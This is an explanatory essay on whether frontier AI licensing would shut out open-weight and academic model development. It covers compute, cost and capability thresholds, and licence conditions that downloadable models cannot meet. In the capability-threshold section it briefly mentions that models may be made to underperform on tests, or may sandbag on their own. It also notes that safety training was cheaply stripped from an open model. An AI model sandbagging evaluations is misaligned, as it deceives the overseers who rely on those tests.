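# Whether frontier AI licensing would foreclose open-weight and academic model development

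## The claim that licensing would end open and academic AI development

Proposals for frontier AI licensing would require developers to get a government's permission before training or releasing the most capable AI models. The idea became widely known in May 2023, when the head of OpenAI recommended it to the US Senate. Within weeks, critics were objecting, as they have since, that licensing would in effect outlaw AI models that anyone can download, shut universities out of the field, and leave the technology to a few companies that keep their models to themselves. The objection became prominent again in July 2026.

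Whether licensing would end open and academic AI development depends on what a licence would cover and require. Much of the public debate has taken place without agreement on either, and often without agreement that licensing was the subject.

### Kinds of openness, kinds of rule

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, keeps the weights, and customers send their requests to a hosted service. Open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama and Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, have weights that anyone can download. For an open-source model, the developer also publishes the code and enough about the training data for others to study, change and share the whole thing. Few developers do this. The ATOM Project,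 which promotes American open models, names Olmo, from the research institute Ai2, as the leading open-source model.

People in this dispute use "open source" for both open-source and open-weight models, usually meaning that the weights are open. *Untangling AI Openness*, a 2026 law review article by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, argues that even distinguishing between the two is too crude. It divides an AI system into eight components, ranging from computing hardware and data to system prompts and the people who do the work, each of which can be more or less open. The article argues that legislators who see openness as all or nothing will turn to prohibition more readily.

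The rules under discussion also vary in strictness. The mildest is a disclosure rule, which requires a developer to publish or report safety plans, tests or incidents but lets the developer decide whether to release a model. A Massachusetts bill that Anthropic endorsed in 2026 is close to this kind of rule, since it would not have required anyone to get permission for a release. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, the bill would have required independent testing for catastrophic risks every six months and public reports of the findings, and the state attorney general could have sued companies that failed to comply.

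Blocking power is stronger. It lets a government stop a release or order a withdrawal, though developers have no general duty to ask first. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for something of this kind in June 2026: as Fiegerman (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Says Government Should Be Able to Block New Models*, reported, he wanted mandatory third-party testing and a government able to stop models that present unacceptable risks. At the top is licensing, under which training or releasing a covered model is unlawful until the government says yes. The agency that OpenAI proposed in 2023, with power to grant licences and take them away, is the standard example. ("Pre-approval" is the same thing for a single release.)

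Under a blocking power, a developer may release a model unless officials intervene, whereas under a licence it may not release the model until they approve it. For a closed model, the difference can amount to a few weeks' delay, because the government can still act after release. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Trump administration effectively forced two Anthropic models off the market in June 2026. No order could do that to published weights, because other people would already have copies. A government that wants its blocking power to work on open-weight models therefore has to use it before release. If a regulator checks every capable open model before release, the system is quite close to pre-approval, even if the statute calls it something else.

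### What the objection asserts

The argument is that a licence for frontier models would cover open-weight ones, because the threshold would depend on a model's abilities or the amount of computation used to train it, not on how the developer distributes it. The licence would impose conditions such as monitoring users or withdrawing a faulty version, which require control that a developer gives up by publishing the weights. Complying would also cost more than a start-up, a non-profit or a university laboratory can pay. Only large companies with closed models would therefore be left.

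The claim combines two separate arguments, one about control and one about cost, though people usually present them as a single chain. Meta could pay for any amount of testing and still be unable to recall a model it had published. A university group that trained a large model and never released it would have full control over it but no money for lawyers. Both arguments apply only to models above the licensing threshold. The claim also assumes, though its supporters seldom say so, that neither exemptions nor models from abroad would fill the gap.

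"Outlaw" can mean several things here, the most literal being a statute that forbids open release or allows it only for models that officials judge safe enough. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, a 2025 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, cites proposals in Congress that would have licensed only "frontier models with low risk" for open-source deployment.

More often, the claim is that the law would ban nothing outright but would set conditions that no open developer could satisfy. Nobel and colleagues take this view, writing that some proposals "would, in practice, foreclose open release of some frontier models altogether". Their main example is California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Their claim is narrower than the slogan that licensing would end open AI, since it covers only some frontier models.

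The weakest version of the claim is that licensing would have a chilling effect, leaving open release lawful and feasible but making it look too risky to attempt. The AI Frontiers commentary relies mostly on this version. It argues that exemptions for cheap or small models create a "regulatory cliff", where a developer whose open model grows past the threshold faces uncertain liability, and the standards of reasonable care come mainly from companies with closed models.

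Each version of the claim needs different evidence. Readers can check the text of a bill for a ban, and can compare a licence condition with what a publisher of weights is able to do. A chilling effect is much harder to establish, because developers also hold models back for other reasons. The commentary includes two examples from 2025. OpenAI released an open model that was deliberately weaker than its best closed one, and Meta delayed its largest open model and suggested that it might keep later ones behind paywalls. Neither company needed a licence, but both cited uncertainty about risk, and commercial motives presumably played a part.

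The objection also groups open-weight developers with academics, though licensing would affect them differently. Open-weight developers would be subject to it directly. Hardly any university trains frontier models, so the larger effect on academics may be indirect, because they study models that others publish. A rule that placed no licensing duty on universities could still take away much of what their laboratories work on. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a researcher who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing access to Chinese open models would be a "big problem for doing research".

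### The 2023 proposals and the reply to them

The debate began with a proposal recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the official transcript of a hearing held on 16 May 2023. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that the government consider "a combination of licensing and testing requirements for development and release" of models above a threshold of capabilities. Senator Lindsey Graham, drawing a comparison with nuclear power plants, asked whether such tools should need a licence. Altman said yes, and agreed that an agency should be able to revoke it. In answer to Senator John Kennedy, he proposed an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", safety standards with specific tests (such as whether a model can copy itself out of its developer's systems), and independent audits.

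Altman's critics tend to leave out that he wanted to protect smaller developers. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked him to define what the law should cover, he answered that it should not stop small companies, open-source models or researchers "doing work at a smaller scale". He thought the easiest threshold to set would be the amount of computing used in training, but he would have preferred one based on abilities. He suggested two offhand, manipulating people's beliefs or behaviour and helping to create novel biological agents. Later he told Senator Peter Welch that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and that one danger of a new agency was that it could impose a burden that only firms as large as OpenAI could handle. He added that small and open developers would still have to "comply with things", since a smaller model can also do great harm.

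Altman offered room to small open developers, but an open-weight model above the licensing threshold would have needed a licence like any other. This mattered less obviously in 2023, when open models were some way behind the best closed ones, than it does when a model like Kimi K3 comes close to them. Altman also told Senator Cory Booker that he saw benefits as well as danger in having few companies at the leading edge, because there would be fewer to watch, though he wanted enough of them for consumers to have a choice. Anyone who suspected that concentration was part of the appeal of licensing could cite that answer.

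Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who testified beside Altman, supported an agency but warned the same senators about regulatory capture, in which an industry's leading firms bend its regulator to their own advantage. He said rules might keep out the little players by imposing so much burden "that only the big players can do it". Senator Josh Hawley thought agencies nearly always end up captured and suggested letting injured people sue instead. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, wanted rules on particular uses of AI and no new agency, but under pressure from Graham she conceded that some tools might need a licence.

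Altman did not keep pressing the idea. At another Senate hearing in May 2025, he and three other technology executives urged a hands-off approach (Lima-Strong, 2025, in *Transcript*). Fortune (2025) called that testimony "worlds away" from his first appearance.

Markus Anderljung and colleagues made a conditional scholarly case for licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper published in July 2023. They wrote that licensing "may become warranted" if models begin to pose risks to public safety above a high threshold of severity. They distinguished a licence to deploy a model widely from a licence to develop one, and argued that a deployment licence might not be enough because thieves could steal a model or insiders could leak it before deployment. A developer seeking permission to train a model might have to show adequate security against theft, keep registers of risks and incidents,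 and assess the risks before training.

The summary on the page for *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper from the AI policy research centre GovAI, calls open-sourcing of models below the frontier "an important public good" but recommends more caution and "greater restraint" at the frontier. Less open release of the most capable models was therefore an explicit part of the proposal, not a side effect that critics had uncovered. Supporters and critics disagreed about whether this result would be good and how far it would spread below the frontier.

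The fullest reply to the white paper appeared that same month in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023), by Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai. Howard argues that no one can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never be used for harm, just as no one can guarantee this for a computer or a pen. A regulator who insists on a guarantee can therefore get one only by keeping people away from the model itself and letting them use a narrow, supervised service. But people inside the companies keep full access, which is far more useful because they can retrain the model, study its workings, and use it to build the next one faster. If AI becomes as powerful as the advocates of licensing fear, Howard argues, this gap in power is itself dangerous. Licensing makes it worse, because newcomers must ask permission before building anything that matches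 the state of the art, and this creates an incentive to capture the board that grants permission.

Howard also argues that the controls could not work, since weights are easy to copy and volunteers could pool their home computers to train a model. If so, it is not obvious how licensing could concentrate power as thoroughly as he claims. He would presumably answer that licensing stops law-abiding developers but not thieves or states. That is coherent, but the damage would then depend on how many capable developers would obey the law, which he does not estimate.

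He also objects to more than licensing. He opposes every rule that tries to make models themselves safe, as opposed to rules about their use, so his objections would also apply to a mandatory safety standard that required no permit. He does support disclosure, both in the form the European Union was then considering and as a duty to report when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure.

A year later, in *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), Howard sharpened the point about unequal effects by distinguishing release (handing over the model) from deployment (building it into a service or product). The large American laboratories mostly deploy and seldom release, so a law triggered by release would burden their open competitors instead. This is perhaps his most widely applicable argument, since it holds whether the law requires a licence, a test or a certificate.

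The best-known collective statement came from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, in October 2023. Its *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* accepted that open models carry risks, but replied that closed ones do too and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. It called the idea that tight proprietary control is the only protection against large-scale harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst". Anderljung and colleagues had not made that claim, since they valued open release below the frontier. In a more cautious letter in March 2024, reported by Mozilla (2024), Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, asked the White House and Congress to "exercise great caution" over whether and how to regulate the publication of open models.

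### The revival of July 2026

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and reports followed that the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open models. On 24 July, a group of companies responded with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The first version had 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and Mozilla. The letter had 235 by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

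The signatories argue that open weights let universities, start-ups and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own, keep prices down, and save customers from dependence on one supplier. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because developers lose control of the weights once they are released, and modified versions are hard to trace, but they argue that prohibition is the wrong response. They ask for shared computing resources and datasets, and for governments to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". The word "licensing" does not appear in the letter, and the signatories don't say whether a licence or a compulsory test would count as a premature restriction. However, they want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which fits poorly with a rule meant to catch dangers before they cause harm.

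Anthropic, which has released no open-weight models, did not sign the letter. Three days after the letter, Amodei published a reply on Anthropic's behalf, which said the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wrote that banning American firms from using Chinese models would not stop malicious users, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He instead asked for tighter controls on advanced chips going to China, action against industrial-scale distillation (training one model on the outputs of another, which transfers ability cheaply), and mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He cited with approval industry proposals that would entirely exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and academia. He also disputed the letter's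 claims that openness makes safeguards easier to develop and helps defenders more than attackers, and said that testing should settle such questions.

On its face, this is a testing requirement, not a licence. The reply does not specify what should happen to a model that fails, but in his June essay Amodei wanted the government to be able to block it. Under the two proposals combined, the developer of a very capable open model would have to pass a test before publishing and could be refused. Amodei proposes no ban on open weights as a category, but some open models might never be released under his scheme. How many would depend on the test and on whether anyone finds safeguards that still work after a model is downloaded. He mentions early research on such safeguards, some of it Anthropic's own.

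Critics objected without waiting for such details. The headline of Masnick (2026), *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, goes on to charge that the company "just wants to ban everything that makes them good". Much of his anger concerns distillation, which he regards as learning rather than theft, and he considers the complaint hypocritical from an industry that trained its own models on whatever text it could get. Other advocates told Axios that treating distillation as theft could lead to de facto restrictions on open-weight models, including those not trained on another model's outputs. This is a serious concern for open development, but it isn't an objection to licensing, since a government could crack down on distillation without requiring anyone to get a license.

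Each side also accused the other of protecting its own business. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who said Anthropic was using safety to protect its closed models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya called Anthropic's position defensible in principle, but noted that the company is well capitalised. The letter's signatories also have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on. Replit, a coding company that builds on other firms' models, told Forlini that it would welcome price pressure from Chinese models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* suggests that a company's source of income helps predict its view.

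The prediction is not perfect. OpenAI and Google earn most of their AI revenue from closed models, but both signed, though only after people had begun to comment on their absence. Forlini suspects that OpenAI worried about officials deciding which models a company may offer. Such motives are a reason to check a company's claims about costs and risks, but they are not evidence of whether a downloadable model could meet a given licence condition.

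By August the argument had returned to licensing, at least in the words people used. Sacks wrote that a regulatory agency would be "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, with long queues of models waiting for approval. Kahn (2026) recounts in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that Amodei had just insisted that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow down the leading companies and favour smaller rivals, by exempting firms with low revenue or low spending on training. Amodei wanted rules that would "leave room for open-weights models". But the exemptions he described, much like the one Altman had sketched in 2023, depend on a developer's size rather than on whether its models are open.

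Kahn sides with Amodei and compares AI companies to restaurants. San Francisco inspects its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them, even if big chains can meet the rules more easily. The comparison has some force against the complaint about cost, but it does not address the complaint about control. A small restaurant can pass inspection if it spends the money, while the developer of an open-weight model may face a condition it cannot meet however much it spends.

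## Which models a licence would cover

Licence conditions apply only to developers who need a licence, and a threshold usually decides who does. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as a simple rule that compares some quantity with a set value and places heavier duties on whoever exceeds it. The choice of quantity matters a great deal for open models, which vary widely in size. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that some of the ten most downloaded open-weight text models are about 400 times larger than others.

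The two best-known AI thresholds appear in the European Union's AI Act and in an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump rescinded in 2025. Both impose duties such as reporting and safety testing on developers of models above the threshold, but neither requires them to get permission. The two thresholds are still the natural candidates for deciding which models would need a licence.

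### Counting operations

Both thresholds measure training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that computers perform in training a model. The European line is 10^25 FLOP and the American one was 10^26, ten times higher. For a language model, anyone can estimate the total from two numbers that open developers usually publish:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (weights) the model uses on each token, and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of words, it processes in training. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token. The model first predicts the next token, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The training software then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more.

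Apertus is an open-source model from a group of Swiss public institutions that includes the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL. It has 70 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by 7 × 10^10 and by 1.5 × 10^13 gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a little under two-thirds of the European line. The table gives the same calculation for four other open models, using their developers' figures.

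| Model | Developer | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Over 10^25? | Over 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | Ai2 | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | 1.1 × 10^24 | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 32 billion | about 30.5 trillion | 5.9 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Apertus 70B | Swiss public institutions | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
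| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |

A licensing threshold of 10^25 would have covered one of the five models in the table, from Meta, which could easily pay for lawyers. A threshold of 10^26 would have covered none of them, so at that level the claim that licensing would outlaw open models is wrong for all five. The models from universities and a non-profit are far below 10^26.

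The margin is smaller at the lower threshold. Apertus would have exceeded it if its developers had trained on about 24 trillion tokens, 60% more than they used. Kimi K2.5 came out about six months before Kimi K3, the model behind the dispute of July 2026. A successor to K2.5 with twice as many active parameters and the same amount of training data would take about 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train and need a licence.

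The word "active" matters for the DeepSeek and Kimi models because both are mixtures of experts, which contain many specialised sub-networks and send each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion on any one token. If a regulator put the full number into the formula, the estimate would rise to 6 × 10^25, above Llama's. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, complained that the policies of the time did not say how to treat such models. A law that counts the operations computers actually perform should produce the lower figure, since the idle sub-networks perform none, but a careful drafter would state this explicitly.

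Some proposals set the line much lower. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of proposed international AI agreements, lists four that name a figure for training compute. Two would require licensing or monitoring from 10^25 FLOP and ban training above 10^27. Another would ban training above 10^25. The strictest would regulate models from 10^22 and ban those at or above 10^24, which would make every model in the table illegal, though Olmo 3 exceeds the limit only by a small margin. The objection that regulation would end open frontier development is correct for this last proposal.

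### Money spent and money earned

A law could set its threshold in dollars instead of operations. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) estimated that the computing for a training run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million, and for one of 10^26 about $70 million. They assumed a rather optimistic rental price of $1.80 an hour for Nvidia's H100 chip and excluded the cost of staff and experiments. At those prices, a threshold of $100 million, the figure in California's vetoed SB 1047, falls a little above 10^26 FLOP and would exempt all five models in the table.

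Cost and compute thresholds diverge as computing gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computing a dollar buys on chips used for machine learning doubles about every 2.1 years. After two doublings, the $7 million run would cost less than $2 million, so much smaller developers could reach a fixed compute threshold. A fixed dollar threshold would become more lenient, because $100 million would buy four times as much training. An open developer with a steady budget should therefore prefer a dollar threshold, but a regulator worried about what models can do should not prefer one.

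Dollar costs are also harder to audit. A university that trains a model on a public supercomputer may pay far less than the market price, and a company may have a private discount. Bommasani and colleagues think monetary cost is difficult to compare across developers, and they prefer compute if a law must use a measure of this kind.

Thresholds can also depend on the developer rather than the model. Amodei, for example, has suggested exempting firms with low revenue or low spending on training. Unless the law added a second test for the model itself, this would exempt start-ups and small non-profits even if their models were highly capable, and it would cover all models from Meta and Nvidia, including modest ones. This kind of threshold addresses the complaint about cost more directly than any other.

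Bommasani and colleagues nevertheless advise against general measures of company size. DeepSeek showed that a small organisation can build an influential and potentially risky model. Counting employees may make OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI look small, and it would cover large companies from other industries that are only trying out AI. Revenue is a poor measure for universities, because a large one can take in billions of dollars a year while its AI laboratory has very little. Spending on training would be a better measure. A size exemption also does nothing about the safety concern behind licensing, because people can copy weights from a ten-person firm as easily as from Meta.

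### Ability and official judgement

Under a capability threshold, the kind Altman preferred in 2023, any model that reaches a given level on certain tests, such as finding flaws in software, would need a licence. A small model could therefore need a licence even when a huge open model that does nothing dangerous would not.

A capability threshold comes closest to the purpose of licensing, but it is hard to administer. As Heim and Koessler explain, testers can rarely prove that a model lacks an ability, and slight changes in a question's wording can produce very different scores. Developers can choose convenient tests. They may also make a model underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and a deceptive model may even do this itself. Nobody can test a model before it exists, so regulators could use a capability threshold to require a licence for releasing a model, but hardly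 for training one.

Officials can also decide case by case. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, but the European Commission can designate a model below that threshold based on criteria such as its size, training data, abilities and number of users. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a biology model that took 10^24 FLOP to train. That is a tenth of the threshold and slightly less than the estimated amount for Olmo 3.

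If officials can designate models for licensing, no developer can be sure in advance that its model will be exempt. A developer can calculate training compute as 6 × N × D before buying any computing time, but it cannot predict what an official will conclude a year later. For a small open developer, this uncertainty could be the main deterrent in a licensing law, even if officials seldom used the power. Official judgement can also help developers, since the AI Act lets the provider of a model above the compute threshold argue that it poses no systemic risk.

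The number of users is an especially awkward criterion for open models. The AI Act treats 10,000 registered business users in the EU as a sign of high impact. A company with a hosted service can count its customers, but Bommasani and colleagues note that publishers of downloadable weights often don't know how many people are running them. An official might therefore designate a popular open model for its reach when its developer has no figures to offer in response.

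### Why a model under the line may not stay there

In February 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* reported that no known model had exceeded 10^26 FLOP. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning, in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, cited estimates that two publicly available models exceeded 10^26 FLOP and about 30 exceeded 10^25. Their median forecasts for the end of 2028 were 165 models above 10^25 FLOP (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (90% interval 45 to 148).

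Kumar and Manning got these figures by projecting that the computing devoted to AI would grow about fourfold a year, assigning part of it to training, and dividing that part among large and small models in the proportions of 2017 to 2023. Their database includes only notable models, which probably makes the count too low, but they made no allowance for developers who avoid a regulated category, which could make it too high. They also did not separate open models from closed ones, so the forecast cannot show how many open developers a licence would reach. It does show that a threshold chosen to cover a few of the largest developers can cover many more within a few years if it is not raised. This was a practical problem in Europe by April 2026. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 in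 the coming months.

While more models cross the threshold, those below it are also becoming more capable, partly because of training that the formula leaves out. After the main run, developers refine a model with further training. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model attempts many problems, a program or another model grades the attempts, and the training software makes successful approaches more likely. Each token of an attempt takes about two operations per active parameter to generate and about six more to learn from. An estimate based on the original training data includes none of these operations.

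Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such refinements can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. If so, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with as much as 2 × 10^25. The refinements usually take little compute. In the 2024 figures they give, this was around 1% of the compute of the main run, and 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from one small robotics model. Reinforcement learning has since become a much bigger part of training.

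A law can include the extra operations in the total, as a recital of the AI Act does for fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Heim and Koessler would leave them out, partly because other people repeatedly fine-tune the same model, and recounting each time would bring many more developers under the law. The choice matters most to open developers, because theirs are the models that strangers fine-tune.

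A count of training operations excludes inference compute, the computing used to run a model after training. Many models give better answers when users spend more of it by letting them reason for longer or by generating several answers and picking the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the existing compute thresholds it examined attaches any obligation to inference compute. Closing this gap would be difficult for open models, because a developer who publishes weights does not know at release how much computing other people will use to run them, whereas the operator of a hosted service can cap each customer's use.

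Distillation causes further problems for a compute threshold. Fenwick, a law firm, notes in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* that a small "student" model can come close to the ability of its large "teacher" and still take less than 10^25 FLOP to train. A rule based only on compute would require a licence for the teacher but not for the student. If the student's weights are open, anyone can download a model with most of the ability that the threshold was meant to keep under supervision.

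Counting the compute used to generate the student's training text does not solve this. Suppose a teacher with 100 billion active parameters generates a billion tokens for the student. At two operations per parameter per token, that takes 2 × 10^20 FLOP, one fifty-thousandth of the European threshold. A law could add the teacher's entire training compute to the student's total, but any model trained on some text from a frontier chatbot would then count as a frontier model, including many student projects. Developers would also have to know and disclose where all their training text came from.

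Besides distillation, *Beyond Training* lists four ways to stay under the compute threshold, which the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, enlarging an existing model, and using unusually large amounts of compute for inference. Open weights make the first three much easier, because a newcomer can build on models that others have paid to train. Fenwick suggests that the AI Act could still cover a distilled model because of its capabilities, regardless of its compute total. That would close the gap, but it would also bring other developers under the rules.

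### What a capability test would reach

A Stanford-led group showed in early 2025 how little computing it can take to make a capable model from an existing one. The researchers fine-tuned an open 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba on 1,000 problems with reasoning generated by a Google model. The fine-tuning took under half an hour on 16 chips, which is less than 10^20 FLOP even if the chips ran at full speed. The resulting model beat o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model released months earlier, on tests of competition mathematics.

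Skill at mathematics competitions is not a reason to license a model. But if the same method worked for finding software flaws, the resulting model would fall below a compute threshold by a factor of 100,000, while a capability threshold would require a university group to get a licence for an afternoon's work. A regulator would have to test models trained with so little compute to license the dangerous ones without also burdening harmless academic work.

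The difficulty grows when the starting model is already above the threshold. If Kimi K3 needed a licence because of its abilities, a student who fine-tuned it to summarise medical records would start and end with a covered model, even if the fine-tuning added nothing dangerous. Whether the student needed permission would depend on whether the law applied to all the finished model's abilities or only to what the fine-tuning had added.

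Some supporters of stricter control would classify the finished model. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose sorting AI systems into three tiers by capability, autonomy, field of use, and purpose and demonstrated safety. A system's highest result on any of these measures would decide its tier, and developers could not publish the weights of top-tier systems. Training compute could raise a model's tier but not lower it, so a model trained below a compute threshold could still be in the top tier. Toh and Jain also argue that a safety evaluation of an original model reveals little about its derivatives. They cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing.

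That is a sound reason to distrust a single test of the original model. Applied fully, though, it would mean testing the derivatives too, and there are many of them. Özcan and colleagues counted more than 200,000 text-generation models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in 2025. Heim and Koessler would repeat the tests only periodically, or when an altered version amounts to a new family of models. This would spare nearly all university fine-tunes but would miss some versions whose makers had removed the safeguards.

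A licence could cover academic biologists even if they don't start from a frontier model. Toh and Jain would put systems for biological design in a higher tier than general systems of equal ability. The 2023 executive order similarly set a lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, at 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of its general threshold. Heim and Koessler say specialised biological tools generally need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, and warn that a compute rule for them could reach a large number of developers. Hooker adds that at least one biological model had already exceeded the biological threshold sixfold without posing a clearly greater risk than earlier ones.

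A separate compute threshold for later training would protect small projects better. One of the international proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* would ban post-training above 10^23 FLOP. A developer would have to train a 70-billion-parameter model on nearly 240 billion more tokens to reach that limit, far more than an ordinary academic fine-tune uses. The Stanford group's run would be far below that limit, but so would a run of the same size that taught a model to attack computer networks.

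### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude proxy for danger, but they support compute thresholds because regulators can use them early and cheaply. More compute generally improves a model's predictions of text, better predictions generally bring more abilities, and more abilities generally bring more risk, though each of these relationships is imprecise. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, a data-centre operator can help check the figure without seeing the model, and a developer who deliberately reduces compute will usually end up with a worse model. Because compute costs money, a well-chosen threshold also leaves out most start-ups and academics.

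They want to use compute to select models for a closer look, then capability tests to help decide what safeguards each one needs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise treats compute thresholds as an initial filter that cannot substitute for thresholds based on capability or risk.

This argument supports reporting and testing more readily than licensing. Heim and Koessler say that a crude measure should go with cheaper and less final requirements, and that stricter requirements call for higher thresholds. A threshold that wrongly catches a harmless open model burdens its developer much more under licensing. A reporting rule would require the developer to fill in forms and perhaps run some tests, while a licensing rule would prevent it from publishing the model until an official agreed that it was harmless.

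Hooker argues against compute thresholds, first because some small models outperform much larger ones. Llama 3 8B easily beats Falcon 180B, an open model from 2023 with more than twenty times as many parameters. On a public leaderboard, the best scores from models with under 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39% to about 77% in two years. Hooker also objects that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26, and that researchers are poor at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. A single threshold may even penalise useful work on multilingual models such as Apertus, because they need extra compute for every language they cover.

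Comparisons such as Falcon against Llama set an older, larger model against a newer, smaller one. They show that a fixed compute threshold becomes outdated, which Heim and Koessler accept. They are weaker evidence against using compute as a first filter, which relies on comparing models built at the same time by similar methods. Distillation is a better argument for Hooker's side, because it breaks the link between compute and ability even among models from the same month.

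Most later work takes a middle position. Bommasani and colleagues concluded in June 2025 that a law should not rely on training compute alone, and that compute, if used at all, is probably best used as an initial filter. They also want regulators to be able to change both the threshold and the measure it is based on. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes better algorithms as the most widely discussed structural threat to compute-based regulation, since they keep reducing the compute needed for any given ability.

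Agreement that the threshold must change leaves open whether to raise or lower it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, so that it keeps covering models of the same ability. But they also put any given ability within reach of more start-ups and academics, which is a reason to raise it. Heim and Koessler acknowledge this dilemma. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that the European Commission can change its threshold without full parliamentary approval, but that how experts would choose the new one remains unresolved.

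European governments have mostly wanted to raise the EU's threshold for "systemic" AI models. France and Germany pushed for a higher one to ease the burden on local firms, and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). As of April 2026, the Commission had not committed to a revision, so an open developer planning a model for the following year could not be sure whether it would fall above or below the threshold.

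The threshold could instead be set relative to other models, so that it moves as they advance. Hooker would give extra scrutiny each year to the top 5 to 10 percent of models on an index of several measures, not just compute. Kumar and Manning examined a threshold that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. In their median forecast, this would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, while the number above any fixed threshold would keep rising.

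A moving threshold of that kind would exempt open developers for as long as they used much less compute than the leaders. If the largest run reached 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25, and every model in the table would be exempt, including Meta's. The drawback is that the threshold could rise each year past models that regulators had thought worth checking the year before, even though training a bigger model does not make existing ones less useful to an attacker.

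## Licence conditions that a downloadable model cannot meet

Most proposed licence conditions assume that the model runs on computers its developer controls. This is true of a closed model unless someone steals the weights, but it stops being true of an open-weight model once someone downloads it.

Toh and Jain list what a model's host can still do after release: monitor and cap use, cut off particular users, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and retire the model. A developer that publishes the weights loses these powers over every copy that someone else holds. Whether the developer can still meet a licence condition often depends on its wording, and a small change can make an impossible condition routine.

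### The usual conditions

A closed developer can shut a model down by stopping the servers that run it. An open developer can stop its own hosted version, if it has one, and delete the download page. It cannot build in a reliable off switch before release, because anyone who holds the weights can run them on a disconnected computer and remove any code that checks for authorization. An open developer therefore cannot meet a licence condition that requires it to shut down every copy, but shutting down its own service is no harder for it than for a closed developer.

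Withdrawing a faulty version raises the same problem, but an open developer can publish a corrected model, and many users will switch to it. People install patches for ordinary software because the flaw puts them at risk. A flaw in an AI model's safeguards mostly endangers other people, and anyone who wants to exploit it can keep the old version. An open developer can therefore meet a duty to publish corrections, but not a duty to make sure that users adopt them.

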